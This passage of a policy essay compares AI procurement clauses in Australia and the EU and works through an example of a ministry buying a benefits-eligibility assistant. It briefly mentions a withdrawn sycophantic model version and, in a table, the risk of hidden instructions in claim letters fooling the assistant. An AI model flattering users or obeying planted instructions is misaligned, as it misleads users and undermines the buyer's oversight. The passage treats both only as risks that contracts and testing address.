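The Australian notice period is three times the 30 days that the US clause gives for a major version, long enough to run a test of 1,140 cases and leave time for corrections. It applies to retraining and changes in settings as well as new versions. If the buyer finds the service materially worse after a change, it can demand a repair plan, and it can end the contract or reduce its scope if the seller fails to fix the problem. But the template refers to the clause on termination for convenience, not for fault, so the buyer should check beforehand what it would owe.

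The 90-day rule, read literally, would also delay corrections of errors. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic version of GPT-4o within days in April 2025, but under this rule it would have had to wait until late July. A filter against a new kind of attack could face the same delay. Buyers should add an exception for urgent repairs, with notice and testing afterwards. They should also keep the template's optional section on acceptance testing, because the right to test a changed model depends on it.

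An integrator may also be unable to give 90 days' notice. Anthropic promises customers of its own API at least 60 days' notice. OpenAI gave 92 days for the API versions of GPT-4o that it will shut down in January 2027, which would leave an integrator two days to choose a replacement and write to the agency. The optional right to return to an older version also fails if the developer has switched off that hosted model, because the integrator cannot restore it.

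The template indirectly lets the buyer pin a model version, because the seller may use only the underlying model named in the specification or one that the buyer approves. If the specification names an exact version, the seller needs approval to use any other, but if it names only a family of models, the seller has much more freedom to change versions.

The EU clauses are weaker on changes. They define a "substantial modification" as a change that the supplier did not plan for in its initial assessment and that affects compliance or the system's purpose. Such a change leads to a new assessment, new documents and the right to another audit. A supplier that lists "regular upgrades of the underlying model" among its planned changes might avoid all of these. The clauses also set no notice period, so the buyer could learn of a new model on the day it arrives. Adding two sentences would fix most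 of this, one stating that every change of model version is substantial and the other setting a notice period.

The EU clauses rely on the main agreement for remedies. A supplier that misses the deadline for correcting a fault found in an audit is automatically in default, but the clauses contain no terms on liability. An Australian buyer can also stop the system immediately, because the seller must provide a way to switch it off.

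### A benefits assistant built on an American model

Suppose a ministry in an EU country signs a contract in January 2027 for an assistant that reads benefit claims and recommends whether each claimant is eligible. An integrator builds the assistant on a US developer's model, using the developer's API. The developer has signed the code of practice, and the ministry's contract includes the high-risk clauses.

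The ministry can get good evidence about the finished assistant by demanding the integrator's test reports and logs, interviewing its staff and visiting its offices. It can also set the accuracy standard. For example, it could allow no more than two severe errors, such as recommending refusal for someone entitled to the benefit, on 628 old claims that the integrator has never seen. As the New York calculations showed, passing that test would support a severe error rate below 1%.

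The difficulties begin when the ministry asks about the model underneath.

| What the ministry wants to know | Who knows | How it can ask | Where the chain breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often are recommendations wrong? | Ministry and integrator, after testing | Its own tests and the contract | It holds, if the contract sets a standard |
| Can a hidden instruction in a claim letter fool the assistant? | Integrator, after testing | The contract | Partly holds; the developer's own attack tests may stay private |
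| Have the developer's filters or servers changed? | Developer | Through the integrator | The developer may not have told the integrator |
| Was the training data suitable? | Developer | Public summary | The integrator has never seen the data |
| Has the model caused a serious incident elsewhere? | Developer and AI Office | Public announcements | The reports go to the authorities |
| Does the developer protect the model from theft? | Developer and AI Office | Public documents | The audit right covers only the integrator |

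The clearest mismatch concerns training data. The EU clauses make the supplier promise that all data used to develop the system is relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. In a drafting note, the European Commission warns that this term assumes the supplier or its subcontractors have full access to the data. The integrator doesn't, so if it signs anyway, it makes a promise it cannot check, and the ministry gains a possible legal claim but no evidence about the data. It would be more honest to limit the promise to data the integrator chose, such as the benefit rules the assistant retrieves, and to use the developer's public summary for the rest.

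The audit right has a similar limit. If the integrator failed to produce the developer's test results, the ministry could declare it in default and might win the dispute. But the ministry would still not have the results, and it might have to switch off a working assistant.

From December 2027, the EU AI Act should make it easier to get information through part of the supply chain. Article 25 will require the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. A developer could avoid this requirement by forbidding high-risk uses of its model. Even a cooperative developer might give only what the integrator needs and nothing for the ministry's own auditors.

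The ministry has the most bargaining power before it awards the contract, while the integrator still wants the sale. It could require bidders to supply a letter in which the developer names the model version, promises a period of notice before changes, and offers a confidential review of specified test results. Bidders whose developers refuse would have to explain how they will manage without this evidence. A large ministry, or several buying together, might get such a letter, but a small municipality probably wouldn't and would do better to join a national purchase.

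The ministry could instead buy the model directly from the developer or a cloud provider and pay the integrator only for the software around it. It would have its own contract with the company that runs the model, and could negotiate for notice and test results itself. But it would look even more like the provider of the system, with all the duties that brings, and it would have to manage the dispute if the two firms blamed each other for a failure.

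### Adoption and criticism

The European Commission first offered the EU clauses in 2023, for buyers to use voluntarily and adapt to each purchase. The Australian state of New South Wales has gone further by putting AI clauses into its standard technology contracts for purchases from August 23, 2025, according to the NSW Government's *ICT Services Scheme*. Making the clauses standard probably matters more than the quality of their wording, because they stay in the contract unless a busy contracting officer removes them.

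The national clauses are not mandatory, but Dawson, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *New model clauses for AI and what they mean for procurement*, expect other customers to follow them at least in part. Pollock (2026), in *DMP2's Software and Cloud module updated to combat ambiguity, unclear guidance*, reports that buyers and sellers on Australia's national technology marketplace asked for clearer and stronger AI obligations and practical guidance on enforcing them. The Digital Transformation Agency responded by strengthening the AI clauses and clarifying each side's responsibilities. The request for guidance resembles what US officials told GAO, and suggests that a clause is of limited use to staff who have never enforced one.

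Large central deals may affect more agencies than any template. *DTA signs single sourcing agreement with Microsoft* (Bushell-Embling, 2026) describes a five-year arrangement, starting in July 2026, through which Australian agencies can buy Microsoft's Copilot assistant. An omission from that arrangement could affect every agency that buys through it, as with GSA's shared contracts.

*No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, by the procurement law scholar Sanchez-Graells, is the most detailed criticism of the EU clauses. He calls the article on accuracy and security "an empty shell" because it leaves the substance to two annexes, one blank and the other almost blank. He argues that buyers with little skill will fill them in with whatever the vendor proposes, and that the few with enough skill would have written similar terms anyway. He also fears that the clauses will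 make buyers feel safer than they are.

Sanchez-Graells is right about the annexes, but the Commission could hardly have filled them in, because no single accuracy figure would suit both a benefits assistant and a tool that sorts emails. His proposal for a library of worked examples seems the best answer, since another ministry could easily adapt the standard of two severe errors in 628 claims. He also wants an independent authority to approve AI purchases and certify the standards behind them. That would help weak buyers most, but the authority would need the same scarce testers as everyone else, and every purchase would have to wait for its approval.

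His criticism of the light version matters more for ordinary chatbots. He found that the 2023 text had no standard terms on corrective action or audit, and he later called the 2025 update "really minor". According to the Oregon State Bar's guide to the clauses, the light version is for systems that are not high-risk but could still endanger people's safety or rights. A chatbot like New York's, which gave illegal advice without deciding anyone's case, would probably fall into this group. A city buying one should check that its contract covers corrective action and audit and, if necessary, copy the terms from the high-risk version.

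Integrators can object, as in the United States, that they cannot answer for a model they do not control. This objection is stronger under the EU clauses, which contain no detailed rules for passing duties on to a developer. The Digital Transformation Agency warns buyers that sellers may charge more if they have to set up a risk management system, and suggests keeping the most demanding version for complex, higher-risk projects. Under the EU clauses, the supplier normally gets no extra fee for the required work, so it will presumably include the cost in its bid. Buyers can ask bidders to price the testing and documentation terms separately to find out what the evidence costs.
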